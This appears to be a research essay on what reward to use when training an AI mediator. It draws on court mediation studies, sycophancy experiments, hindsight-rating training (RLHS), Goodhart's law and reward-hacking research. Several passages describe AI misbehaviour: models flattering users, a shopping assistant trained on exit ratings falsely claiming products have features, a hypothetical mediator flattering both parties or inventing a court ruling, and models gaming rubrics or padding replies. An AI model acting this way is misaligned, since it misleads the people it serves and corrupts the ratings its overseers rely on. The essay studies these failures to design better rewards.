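Lorig Charkoudian, who designed the custody study, used much the same method for the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016). The 269 participants had come to court for a trial over a small civil claim and used mediation, or sometimes a settlement conference, that day. The researchers reached 114 of them three to six months later.

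Again, people who reached an agreement left more satisfied and were more likely to say that the other person had listened, taken responsibility or apologized. Months later, agreement had no significant effect on any of the outcomes. One of these later outcomes covered wanting a good relationship with the other person and being able to talk to them about concerns. The estimated effect on it was slightly negative, but could easily be due to chance.

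The two Maryland studies are less consistent about what mediators should do.

| What the mediator did more of | Custody cases | Small claims cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Fewer agreements; parents better able to work together at six months | No clear effect on agreement or on later outcomes |
| Eliciting | More agreements; no clear effect at six months | More agreements; fewer returns to court; more people changed their approach to conflict |
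| Offering opinions and solutions | No clear effect | No clear effect on the day; less satisfaction with the outcome months later |
| Directing | More adversarial filings | No separate group of directing behaviours |
| Caucus | Better ratings of the mediator; less hope of working together | More people felt pressured; more returns to court |

Eliciting has the best record, since it was associated with more agreements and no harm in both studies. Reflecting was associated with a long-term benefit in the custody study but not in the small claims study. This may be because parents have to keep dealing with each other, while only about a quarter of the small claims participants in the follow-up had a personal relationship with the other side, which left less to improve. The custody result may also have been due to chance.

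The finding about mediators' own opinions and solutions suggests that evaluating a mediator only on the day may miss later harm. Suppose the model suggests that Ben take two early shifts a week. Both partners may like the idea at the time, but by March Ben may feel that he is getting up at three for an arrangement that wasn't his own idea. The small claims study can't confirm this explanation. It also added legal analysis to the group of opinions and suggestions it measured at follow-up, which may partly explain the apparent change from harmless to harmful.

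The caucus results are harder to reconcile. In small claims, more caucus time was associated with complaints that the mediator had controlled the outcome and kept issues from coming out, whereas among custody parents it was associated with a better view of the mediator. Caucuses were more common in small claims, taking up about 10 percent of session time among the people followed up, and the sessions were shorter. Perhaps a private meeting feels considerate to a parent who fears another argument, but feels like haggling to someone in court over an unpaid bill. In both settings, caucusing did not produce more agreements, and people came away feeling worse about their chances of resolving the dispute.

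### Why settled cases return to court less often

Other research on the same courts seems to show that agreement does have lasting effects. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared people who tried mediation or a settlement conference with people who went to trial on days when no mediator was there. Cases settled with a mediator's help were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year than all other cases, including those the parties settled on their own.

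This is compatible with the small claims study, which estimated that a full agreement cut the odds of going back to court by about 80 percent. But that estimate rests on 97 cases, and the plausible values range from a 96 percent cut to a 15 percent increase. The study found no significant effect, but it was too small to tell whether agreement makes a return to court less likely.

Agreement could also easily reduce some of the court filings that the researchers counted without making the parties any friendlier. Requests to take money from someone's wages, for example, enforce a judgment, and a settled case may never have produced one. The researchers also counted appeals, which people are less likely to bring against terms they accepted.

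Trying mediation seems to improve later relations whether or not it produces an agreement. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016), the full report on the comparison, found that three to six months later, people who had gone through mediation had a better relationship with and attitude toward the other person than people who had gone to trial. Charkoudian and colleagues estimated the effect of the process separately from the effect of reaching an agreement, and reported that the benefits did not depend on reaching one.

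Choosing trial cases from days without a mediator helped avoid comparing people who accepted mediation with people who refused it, but it didn't solve the problem completely. Everyone in the mediation group had agreed to mediation, while the trial group presumably included some people who would have refused. The researchers also reached only 166 of the 402 people they tried to contact for the follow-up.

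A bigger difficulty is that nobody controls who settles. People with milder disputes probably settle more often and go back to court less often, whatever their agreement says. Resolution Systems Institute's *Family* summarizes a New Jersey evaluation in which 75 family cases that settled in mediation led to 34 further motions over two years, while 75 that did not settle led to 104. In a North Carolina survey from the same collection, parents who had settled in mediation were more satisfied three years later. Both results favour agreement, but neither study measured how the parents got on, and in both, the parents who settled may have had less to fight about.

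### Better agreements

A supporter of settlement could reply that these studies count every agreement equally, and that a good agreement should help people more than a bad one. Dean Pruitt and colleagues studied this in *Long-Term Success in Mediation* (1993). They observed 73 sessions of about 75 minutes each at a community mediation centre in Buffalo, New York. They interviewed the parties straight afterwards and phoned them four to eight months later.

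The researchers asked whether each agreement was clear and feasible, and whether it had achieved what the parties wanted. None of these predicted whether, in the long run, the other side kept to the terms, relations were good, or new problems came up. This suggests that a developer who optimizes for joint gain instead of settlement rates would improve the terms of agreements, but not necessarily the parties' later relations.

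Later success was more likely if people had worked on the problem together during the session, and if they thought the procedure had been fair. Pruitt and colleagues concluded that the process matters more than the agreement. But neighbours who can solve a problem together in front of a mediator would probably have been more likely to get on afterwards anyway.

The study also provides little evidence about whether agreeing is better than not agreeing. According to Resolution Systems Institute, 63 of the 73 sessions ended in an agreement, which leaves only ten for comparison. At follow-up, about 60 percent of the parties said the other side had complied, and as many people described the relationship as unpleasant as pleasant. If agreement always improved relations, a centre that settled 86 percent of its cases should have had better results.

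### Parents twelve years later

Random assignment removes most of these doubts, but it is rare in this field. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Child-Informed Mediation* (2013), Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues could find only one published study that had randomly assigned contested custody cases to mediation or litigation. Robert Emery and Melissa Wyer reported that study, of 71 families in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 1987. The mediation was free, took place at the courthouse, and combined problem-solving with therapy.

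Emery and four colleagues followed up the families in *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001). These are some of the differences they found after twelve years, as Resolution Systems Institute reports them:

| | Assigned to mediation | Assigned to litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential parent saw the children at least weekly | 30% | 9% |
| Nonresidential parent saw them once or not at all in the past year | 15% | 39% |
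| Average number of changes to the arrangements | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Twelve years after a few meetings in a courthouse, nonresidential parents who had mediated were also more likely to discuss problems with the other parent and to have a say in how the children grew up. The additional contact did not lead to more conflict between the parents.

The last row of the table shows that parents who mediated changed their arrangements more than four times as often as parents who litigated. *Child custody mediation and litigation* attributes most of these changes to cooperation and flexibility. A child of 14 needs a different schedule from a child of four, and these parents could apparently work one out. If a developer rewarded a model for agreements that last unchanged, these families would score worse than the ones who litigated.

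The benefits had limits. Satisfaction fell over the years in both groups. Fathers remained much more satisfied if they had mediated, but mothers' satisfaction differed little between the groups. More contact also doesn't mean the parents had come to accept the divorce, and after twelve years the researchers found no difference between the groups in the mental health of parents or children. The samples were also small. Each group had about 25 families at the follow-up, so 30 percent against 9 percent is roughly eight families against two.

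The most important limitation for choosing a training target is that the trial randomized whether parents went to mediation, not whether they reached agreement. It is good evidence that mediation as a whole helped parents stay involved, but it can't show whether signing an agreement, the therapy or avoiding a court fight made the difference. It also tested one program in one city decades ago. Ana and Ben resemble these parents in that they have to see each other every morning, but they have no child whose needs might make them cooperate, and either of them can sell and leave.

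### What a decisive study would look like

Researchers can randomly assign the kind of mediation people get, but not whether they agree. Ballard and colleagues randomly assigned mediation in 69 custody cases in Indiana. Some parents had ordinary mediation. Others also met a consultant, who either told them how separation affects children in general or reported on an interview with their own child. The rates of agreement were similar, but parents who had met the consultant wrote agreements with more time for the nonresidential parent and more provisions about how they would communicate. Researchers who compared only the rates of agreement would have missed this difference. The study measured only immediate outcomes, so it does not show whether the better terms led to better relations.

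A larger study could assign each dispute to one of four approaches, using much or little reflecting combined with much or little eliciting. If the Maryland results are right, these groups should settle at different rates. The researchers could then see whether the approach that produced the most agreements also produced the best relations a year later. If it did, rewarding agreement would be an acceptable substitute for rewarding good relations, at least among those approaches. If not, a developer would know how much of one goal a system must give up to achieve more of the other.

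An AI mediator would make such an experiment easier, because one model could follow all four sets of instructions with much the same skill. The Maryland researchers recorded what mediators did but not how well they did it, and the same few mediators ran many of the sessions. The experiment would also give everyone a mediator, which avoids an ethical problem in the Maryland study, where the researchers thought it would be wrong to deny parents mediation for the sake of a control group.

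Even this would not isolate the effect of agreement, because reflecting may improve relations directly. Researchers would need to change something that makes agreement more likely and does little else. A convenient location is a promising candidate. In the custody study, parents who found the location convenient were more likely to agree, and convenience had no significant effect on the other outcomes. A court could randomly offer some people a session closer to home and compare how both groups got on later. The comparison would need a great many cases, because the location would not change whether most people settled.

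Whatever the study assigns people to, it should follow everyone, including those who don't settle, and ask each party about the other after six months, a year and several years. It should include workplace and business disputes as well as custody cases, and name its main outcome in advance so that one chance result among 35 isn't presented as the main finding. The researchers should record returns to court and changes to the agreement, and find out why they happened.

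It would also have to be much bigger than any study so far. If half of the people describe their relationship as good a year after one kind of mediation, and 60 percent do after another, researchers need answers from about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they reach only 43 percent of participants, as in the custody study, they have to start with about 900 in each group, and probably more, because Ana and Ben are describing the same relationship, so their answers aren't independent.

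## Can the parties' own ratings serve as the reward?

A developer who cannot wait a year to find out how Ana and Ben are getting on can ask them both, before they leave, to rate the session's fairness from 1 to 5, and include the average in the reward. This measures perceived fairness quite directly. The rating would also cover other goals if people gave low marks when a mediator had misinformed them, pushed them into a bad deal or set them against each other, but a study of a court in New Mexico gives some reason to doubt that they do.

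### Money and satisfaction at MetroCourt

In 1990 and 1991, researchers followed 603 small claims at the Metropolitan Court in Albuquerque, which heard civil cases worth up to $5,000. Judges decided 323 of them, and 280 went to mediation. The researchers picked cases for mediation at random from new claims, but the parties could refuse. Volunteers with at least 40 hours of training mediated in pairs. They were taught not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court might do.

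*The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) compared how much of each claim the respondent ended up paying. It excluded mediations that produced no agreement and cases where the outcome was mainly nonmonetary, such as a repair. In the table, "Anglo" means white and non-Hispanic. Most of the minority participants were Hispanic.

| | Received as claimants: mediation | Received as claimants: court | Paid as respondents: mediation | Paid as respondents: court |
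|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 71.2% | 73.5% | 62.0% | 56.9% |
| Anglo women | 68.9% | 60.1% | 48.5% | 68.1% |
| Minority men | 39.8% | 55.3% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| Minority women | 45.8% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 75.4% |

Minority men who mediated got an average of $398 on a claim of $1,000, while Anglo men got $712. Part of this gap arose because Anglo men were more likely than minority claimants to be collecting commercial debts, which claimants usually recover. When LaFree and Rack adjusted for such differences in the cases, no group did significantly worse than Anglo men in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 percentage points less of what they claimed than Anglo men did. Minority women received an estimated 15 points less, but only 21 of the claimants were minority women, so this difference could be due to chance. Anglo women did about as well as Anglo men.

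The gap also depended on who mediated. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 71.5 percent of their claims on average and minority claimants 37.4 percent. With two minority mediators, the figures were 60.7 and 49.5 percent. The difference was no longer significant, although this comparison covers only 43 cases.

LaFree and Rack suspect several causes. Respondents conceded less to minority claimants, Anglo mediators treated those claims as more negotiable, and minority claimants cared less about getting money in particular. In one vandalism case, the Anglo neighbours had already admitted to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described the Hispanic claimant as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted.

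*MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993) found that minority claimants were more likely than other claimants to be satisfied with the mediation process. Minority women were the most satisfied, even though they tended to receive less as claimants and pay more as respondents. White women, who paid less in mediation than in court, were the least satisfied.

### Were the people who did worse more satisfied?

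The group that got the least money was the happiest, but this does not show that the same was true of individuals. Within each group, people who recovered more may well have been more satisfied.

Some claimants also wanted something other than money. Minority claimants settled for non-monetary terms twice as often as Anglo claimants (26.1 percent against 12.5 percent), and they were more satisfied when they did. LaFree and Rack describe a Hispanic woman with a jewellery business who sued an Anglo businessman for the cost of a silver belt buckle he had damaged. She accepted a settlement without money. She told the researchers "I was not happy with it" and said she had not felt comfortable confronting him, yet she also reported being "very satisfied" with the outcome. She may have been glad to avoid a fight, or she may have given up a good claim because she felt uneasy. A model trained on her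 rating would treat the session as a success in either case.

*Process Matters* (Howe and Fiala, 2008), a later analysis of 281 small claims mediations from New Mexico in the same years, apparently the same cases, found that neither ethnicity nor gender affected satisfaction. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier ranking, and the two teams may have measured satisfaction differently. Either result is a problem for a developer who wants to use ratings as the reward, because groups that recovered about 40 percent of their claims gave ratings roughly equal to or higher than those from groups that recovered about 70 percent.

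Parties' ratings sometimes depend on how much money is awarded. Resolution Systems Institute's *Small Claims* summarizes an Ontario study in which people were more satisfied with the outcome when the plaintiff won a larger share of the disputed amount. But in a study from Maine, the share of the claim that people settled for was less closely linked to their sense of fairness in mediation than in court. This may be because a judgment officially states what people were owed, which they can compare with what they asked for, while a mediated settlement does not.

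Fairness ratings can also be too high to be useful. If Ana and Ben give every session a 5, a model learns nothing from their ratings. In six Massachusetts district court programs from the same collection, 92 to 100 percent of parties were satisfied with the fairness of the process, but only 40 percent thought mediation had improved their relationship with the other side.

MetroCourt was one court, and its results may not be typical. *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR* (Shack, 2018) describes a review by Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler of 38 studies of bias in mediation and arbitration. The results conflicted, many of the studies were weak, and the reviewers could not draw a firm conclusion, but they believed the evidence pointed to women and minority men doing worse than white men in mediation. The MetroCourt study found no such disadvantage for Anglo women. A developer therefore can't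 assume that an AI mediator will reproduce the Albuquerque gap, and can't rely on satisfaction ratings to reveal the gap if it does. Finding it would require comparing the terms that different groups get in similar disputes.

### Flattery and high marks

MacCoun warned that people in charge can use a process that seems fair to win acceptance while conceding little. A language model can get high ratings even more easily, by telling people they are right.

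*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, on average, endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so these results may not hold for current ones.

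The second part of the study is more relevant to a reward, because it tested how flattery affects people. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a sycophantic adviser, which endorsed their actions, or one that disapproved. Two of the experiments used imagined dilemmas. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI system over eight rounds of chat. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in the real-conflict experiment and in one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, in points on seven-point scales.

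| | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

A developer who collects ratings sees something like the last four rows, which all favour the sycophantic adviser. The person on the other side of the quarrel would care more about the first two rows. When participants wrote a message to that person, 75 percent of those with the disapproving adviser apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic adviser's replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

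Telling people the advice came from an AI system did not protect them, and neither did a cold, machine-like tone. People who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. This is worrying for mediation because a mediator introduces itself as neutral, and Ana has good reason to believe it.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler rather than from flattery making them more stubborn.

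Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, dealt with this by building a neutral adviser, using a second model to remove any approving language from its replies. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic adviser did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that one flattering conversation may do less harm than the table implies.

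The results may differ when conversations are repeated. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, while a control group had none. At every stage, people with the sycophantic system felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. Yet they became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others.

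In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three systems without labels and chose one to continue with. 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best. Those who did were no more likely than the others to say that the system they chose gave the most useful advice.

### What changes with two parties

The participants in these experiments talked to an AI system alone, and the other person in the quarrel never gave a rating. A mediator can flatter both Ana and Ben if it meets them in separate caucuses. Flattery would probably fail if they were in the same room, because praising Ana would annoy Ben.

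Flattery can eliminate the partners' $600 settlement zone the same way a sympathetic hearing can, by making both partners more confident. In a flattering caucus, the model tells Ana that her account is very convincing and that anyone would be hurt in her place, then tells Ben the same. If each partner's confidence rises from 60 to 65 percent, Ana wants at least $6,300 and Ben will pay at most $5,700.

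In a candid caucus, the AI mediator asks Ana and Ben what each could show a judge, and each one's confidence in winning falls to 55 percent. Ana would then accept anything above $5,100, and Ben would pay anything below $6,900. Suppose they rate the mediator as soon as the caucuses end, and both enjoy being flattered more than being questioned this way.

| | Flattering caucuses | Candid caucuses |
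|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Ben's rating | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Average rating | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Room for a cash settlement | None: they are $600 apart | $1,800 |

Averaging the two ratings rewards the model for moving the partners apart. Using the lower rating instead would stop the model from pleasing one partner at the other's expense, but here it gives the same result because both partners are pleased.

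In the Maryland custody study, parents who spent more time in caucus similarly thought better of the mediator but had less hope of solving the dispute together. Flattery is only one possible explanation, and nobody recorded whether the mediators flattered anyone.

If the partners give their ratings at the end of the session instead, a failed negotiation will lower them. Hermann and colleagues found that people who reached an agreement were far more likely to be satisfied with the outcome. But this penalty may be too small to deter flattery. Suppose flattery adds half a point to each rating and failing to settle takes off a full point. Flattery then raises the expected rating as long as it lowers the chance of settlement by less than 50 percentage points. A model trained on this reward would learn to keep flattering people even if that made one in four negotiations fail.

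A developer can look for some of this directly by comparing what the mediator said in the two caucuses. If it told Ana she had a 65 percent chance of winning and told Ben he did too, the chances add up to 130 percent, and an LLM judge with both transcripts could easily detect the contradiction. Praise that makes no claim about the case is harder to catch. "You've been more patient than most people would be" may even be true of both partners, although each will probably hear it as a comment on the other.

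### What ratings can catch

There is still a good case for asking the parties. Each party's rating depends on how the other behaves, as well as on the mediator's charm. Howe and Fiala found that people were more satisfied when the discussion was less angry and hostile, and when they felt they had some power in it. If a model encourages Ana to lecture Ben for half an hour, his rating is likely to fall, and hers may too once he starts shouting back.

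Ratings also reveal disrespect that other measures miss. Suppose the mediator keeps interrupting Ben, gets his name wrong and talks both partners into an agreement that happens to match the bank record. The settlement rate, joint gain and legal result all look fine, and only Ben is likely to report the problem.

People seem to notice this sort of conduct. Alberts, Heisterkamp and McPhee (2005), in *Disputant Perceptions of and Satisfaction with a Community Mediation Program*, videotaped 40 sessions at a court in the American Southwest and surveyed the 108 participants. People thought better of the session when the mediator was more facilitative. The mediator's gender and legal background made no difference. In Howe and Fiala's study, people were more satisfied when they saw the mediator as neutral and in control, and when they had had a chance to give their views. Ana and Ben can judge these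 things for themselves.

The parties are poorly placed to judge whether the terms are good, because this depends on facts they may not have and on events that have not happened yet. A low rating can be misleading for the same reason. Ana may give a 2 to a mediator who asks about the bank record, then change her mind a month later when she realizes that the question saved her from losing in court. Her rating would be more informative if she gave it after she knew the outcome.

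### Ratings given in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a way to get such ratings without waiting. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and the method changes when the rating happens:

1. A person, or a language model playing one, asks the system for advice and makes a decision.
2. Another language model, which they call the world model, simulates what happens next.
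3. An evaluator sees the simulated result and only then rates the advice.
4. Training uses this later rating as the reward.

They tested it mainly on a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Language models played the customers and gave the ratings during training. With ratings taken straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the three sets had it, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

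Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try assistants trained in the two ways. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
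| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who wanted to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid.

The first row matters most to a developer who plans to use exit ratings. People rated the two assistants almost identically when they made their decisions, although only one was misleading them.

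The method works because a hindsight rating reflects the value people get in the simulation, which does not depend on what the system told them. An immediate rating reflects the value they expect after the conversation, and the system can influence that expectation by changing what they believe.

For example, suppose a mediator persuades Ben that he has an even chance of winning in court. Settling for $6,000 then looks better to him than a lawsuit, and he gives a good rating. The simulation then has his accountant find the bank transfer. Ben sees that the settlement left him $3,900 worse off, and his rating falls. Training a model on the second rating removes the incentive to keep Ben uninformed and creates one to ask about bank records.

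### When the simulation is wrong

In the shop, the truth about each product is in a table. A developer who writes a simulated dispute can likewise decide in advance whether Ben repaid the loan, but has no way to look up how Ana will feel in March about the settlement.

Liang and colleagues argue that even if the simulation is inaccurate, the system has no incentive to mislead people, because nothing it tells them can change the simulated result. This is a real advantage, but the system will still learn the simulation's errors. If the world model assumes that people who sign agreements get on better afterwards, hindsight ratings will reward signatures. The follow-up studies from Maryland give little support for that assumption. Liang and colleagues also say that one simple query may not be enough to simulate long, multi-stage processes.

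Keeping the conversation from the world model prevents the assistant from influencing the result, but this protection is much stronger for facts and money than for relationships. The world model can work out whether a television has 8K resolution without reading the sales conversation. But how Ana treats Ben next spring depends partly on what the mediator said to her, so a simulation of their relationship has to take the session into account. The mediator model could then learn to say things that make the simulated Ana forgiving, whether or not they would work on the real one.

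A mediation simulator would also have to show people who refuse a deal what happens afterward. In the human experiment, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If Ana turns down $6,000, she needs to see what a court would have given her, or her hindsight rating will be no better informed than her first one.

Even if both people rate a settlement with accurate hindsight, a developer still has to decide how to combine their ratings. Once the bank transfer comes to light, Ben will give the $6,000 settlement a 1. Ana may also rate the settlement low because she is ashamed of taking the money, or she may give it a 5.

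Before relying on such a simulator, a developer could test it on real disputes. The developer could give the world model descriptions of the Maryland parents' sessions, have it predict how those parents were getting on six months later, and compare the predictions with what the parents told the researchers. A simulator that failed this test would be a poor source of rewards, but passing would show only that it could predict the answers of the 117 parents the researchers managed to reach.

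## What happens to goals the reward leaves out

A rating, a signature or a judge's score covers only some of what Ana and Ben care about, and training increases whatever the measure covers. The economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, a warning popularly known as Goodhart's law and restated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything.

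Settlement rates could also become a poor measure of skill once a model is trained to raise them. Among mediators who are paid the same whether or not the parties settle, a high rate may well be a sign of skill. But a model rewarded for signed agreements will learn any habit that produces them, skilful or not.

### Sixty minutes of mediation

Suppose an AI mediator has an hour with Ana and Ben, which it divides among settling terms, listening to them and checking facts. Each activity is worth the square root of the minutes it gets, and the session is worth the sum of the three. The square root gives each activity diminishing returns. The first four minutes of listening add 2 points, while going from 25 minutes to 29 adds only about 0.4.

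Before training, the mediator spends 10 minutes on closing terms and 25 on each of the other two activities, for a value of √10 + √25 + √25, or 13.2. An equal split would be best, with a value of 13.4. The developer now rewards only closing terms, and over the course of training the mediator gradually spends less time on the other two activities.

| Minutes closing / hearing out / checking | Reward | True value |
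|---|---|---|
| 10 / 25 / 25 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 / 20 / 20 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 30 / 15 / 15 | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| 40 / 10 / 10 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 50 / 5 / 5 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 60 / 0 / 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, but the true value rises a little and then falls, with two-thirds of the fall in the last step. The last few minutes of listening and checking are the most valuable, since it takes less than a minute to ask whether anyone has looked at the bank record.

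Rewarding two of the three activities leads to a 30/30/0 split, worth 11.0. That is much better than 7.7 but still worse than the session before any training.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. If optimization settles on a final state, every feature the reward omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

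Suppose a mediator spends 58 minutes closing terms and two listening, which the reward doesn't count. Moving those two minutes to closing would raise the reward, so the mediator has not yet maximized it. The same argument applies whenever any time goes to an activity the reward doesn't count.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, and mediation meets only some of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a mediator? |
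|---|---|
| More of every feature is better | Roughly: Ana wants to be heard, though not for six hours |
| The features compete for limited resources | Yes: software doesn't tire, but Ana and Ben do |
| The reward depends only on the counted features, and rises whenever one of them does | Often not: listening may help people agree |
| Optimization continues until no higher reward is available | Not usually: developers stop training at some point |

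The third assumption matters most. A goal the reward leaves out can survive if pursuing it also earns the reward. Judging by the Maryland custody study, a reward for agreement would probably preserve asking the parties for solutions, but not reflecting back what they say. The reward also depends only on whether the partners sign. If they sign after 40 minutes, nothing in the last 20 affects the reward, so training neither preserves nor removes listening during that time.

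Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their result unsurprising and add that reaching the minimum may not be bad. For example, if Ana and Ben have already read the bank record, the mediator should spend no time checking facts.

A second theorem shows that harm is certain if trade-offs that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so, as they do with diminishing returns, and at least one uncounted feature can fall far enough. In the example, minutes cannot fall below zero, so the partners lose at most 5.4 points from training. A real mediator can leave Ben uninformed by skipping the bank record, but it can also do worse and misinform him by inventing a court ruling to frighten him into signing.

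### Paying people for what is easy to measure

Economists had studied this problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Factory workers paid by the piece may make shoddy goods or wear out the machines.

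Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same worker's attention. A fixed wage can be the best contract even if the employer can measure part of the job well. This supports the rule against paying mediators by result and the Postal Service's decision not to set a target for settlements.

Direct evidence on how settlement quotas affect human mediators is scarce, but *Mediating in Courts* (2025) gives some reason to worry about them. It examined court records from Missoula County, Montana, from 2019 to 2023, and found that a substantial portion of mediated agreements later fell apart and needed further action from a judge. Landlord–tenant cases were also less likely to settle when the tenant had representation. A mediator with a quota would get credit even for the agreements that fell apart,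 and would have a reason to prefer tenants without representation. But the records do not show that any mediator in Missoula had a quota or behaved this way.

Reinforcement learning has no real equivalent of a fixed wage, since a model learns nothing when every response earns the same reward. The closest substitute is to train the model to imitate good human mediators, who presumably listen and check facts without anyone scoring them for it, though the model would also learn their faults.

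### How reward models failed in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of true quality using GPT-3 models that are now long out of date. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

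In one method, called best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* replies and the developer keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. As *n* grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected replies have moved from what the language model would normally write. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement wears off. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

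Larger reward models and more ratings led to higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That should worry a developer who can afford to have only a few hundred mediations rated, although newer models may need fewer comparisons.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found the same curve when it used a checker to pick the best of many answers. With an exact checker, which ran each answer to test it, true quality rose steadily to 0.83 as the number of answers grew. With a learned checker, quality peaked at around 512 answers and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Mediation has few exact checkers. The bank record comes close, but only on whether Ben paid.

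### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in ways that damage the goal behind that reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys forms ranging from padding and flattery to tampering with tests.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the 60-minute example. They rewarded a small model for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, and limited each reply to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The model was supposed to end with a yes or no answer to a legal question, but the answer did not affect the reward. Replies grew until they filled the limit, and the share with a proper answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. Accuracy over 320 questions fell from 50 to 7 percent. On the 35 or so questions the model still answered, it was right 66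 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent before training. This is a small sample, but it suggests that accuracy fell mostly because replies ran out of room, not because the model got worse at legal questions. Sahoo and Shenk could not rule out that it had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer.

A longer list of criteria still has gaps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge checking each answer against a detailed rubric. With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. By the end of the medical run, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65 percent of the newly credited rubric items, up from 39 percent near the start.

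A much better judge reduced this problem but exposed another. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86 percent of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when they judged without it.

| Quality of the answers | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
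| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to errors it should avoid. A rubric for mediators would easily end up with the same imbalance, because "Summarizes each side's interests" is easy to write, but nobody can list every way to mislead Ben. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and used models as the final judges, so the exact figures are uncertain.

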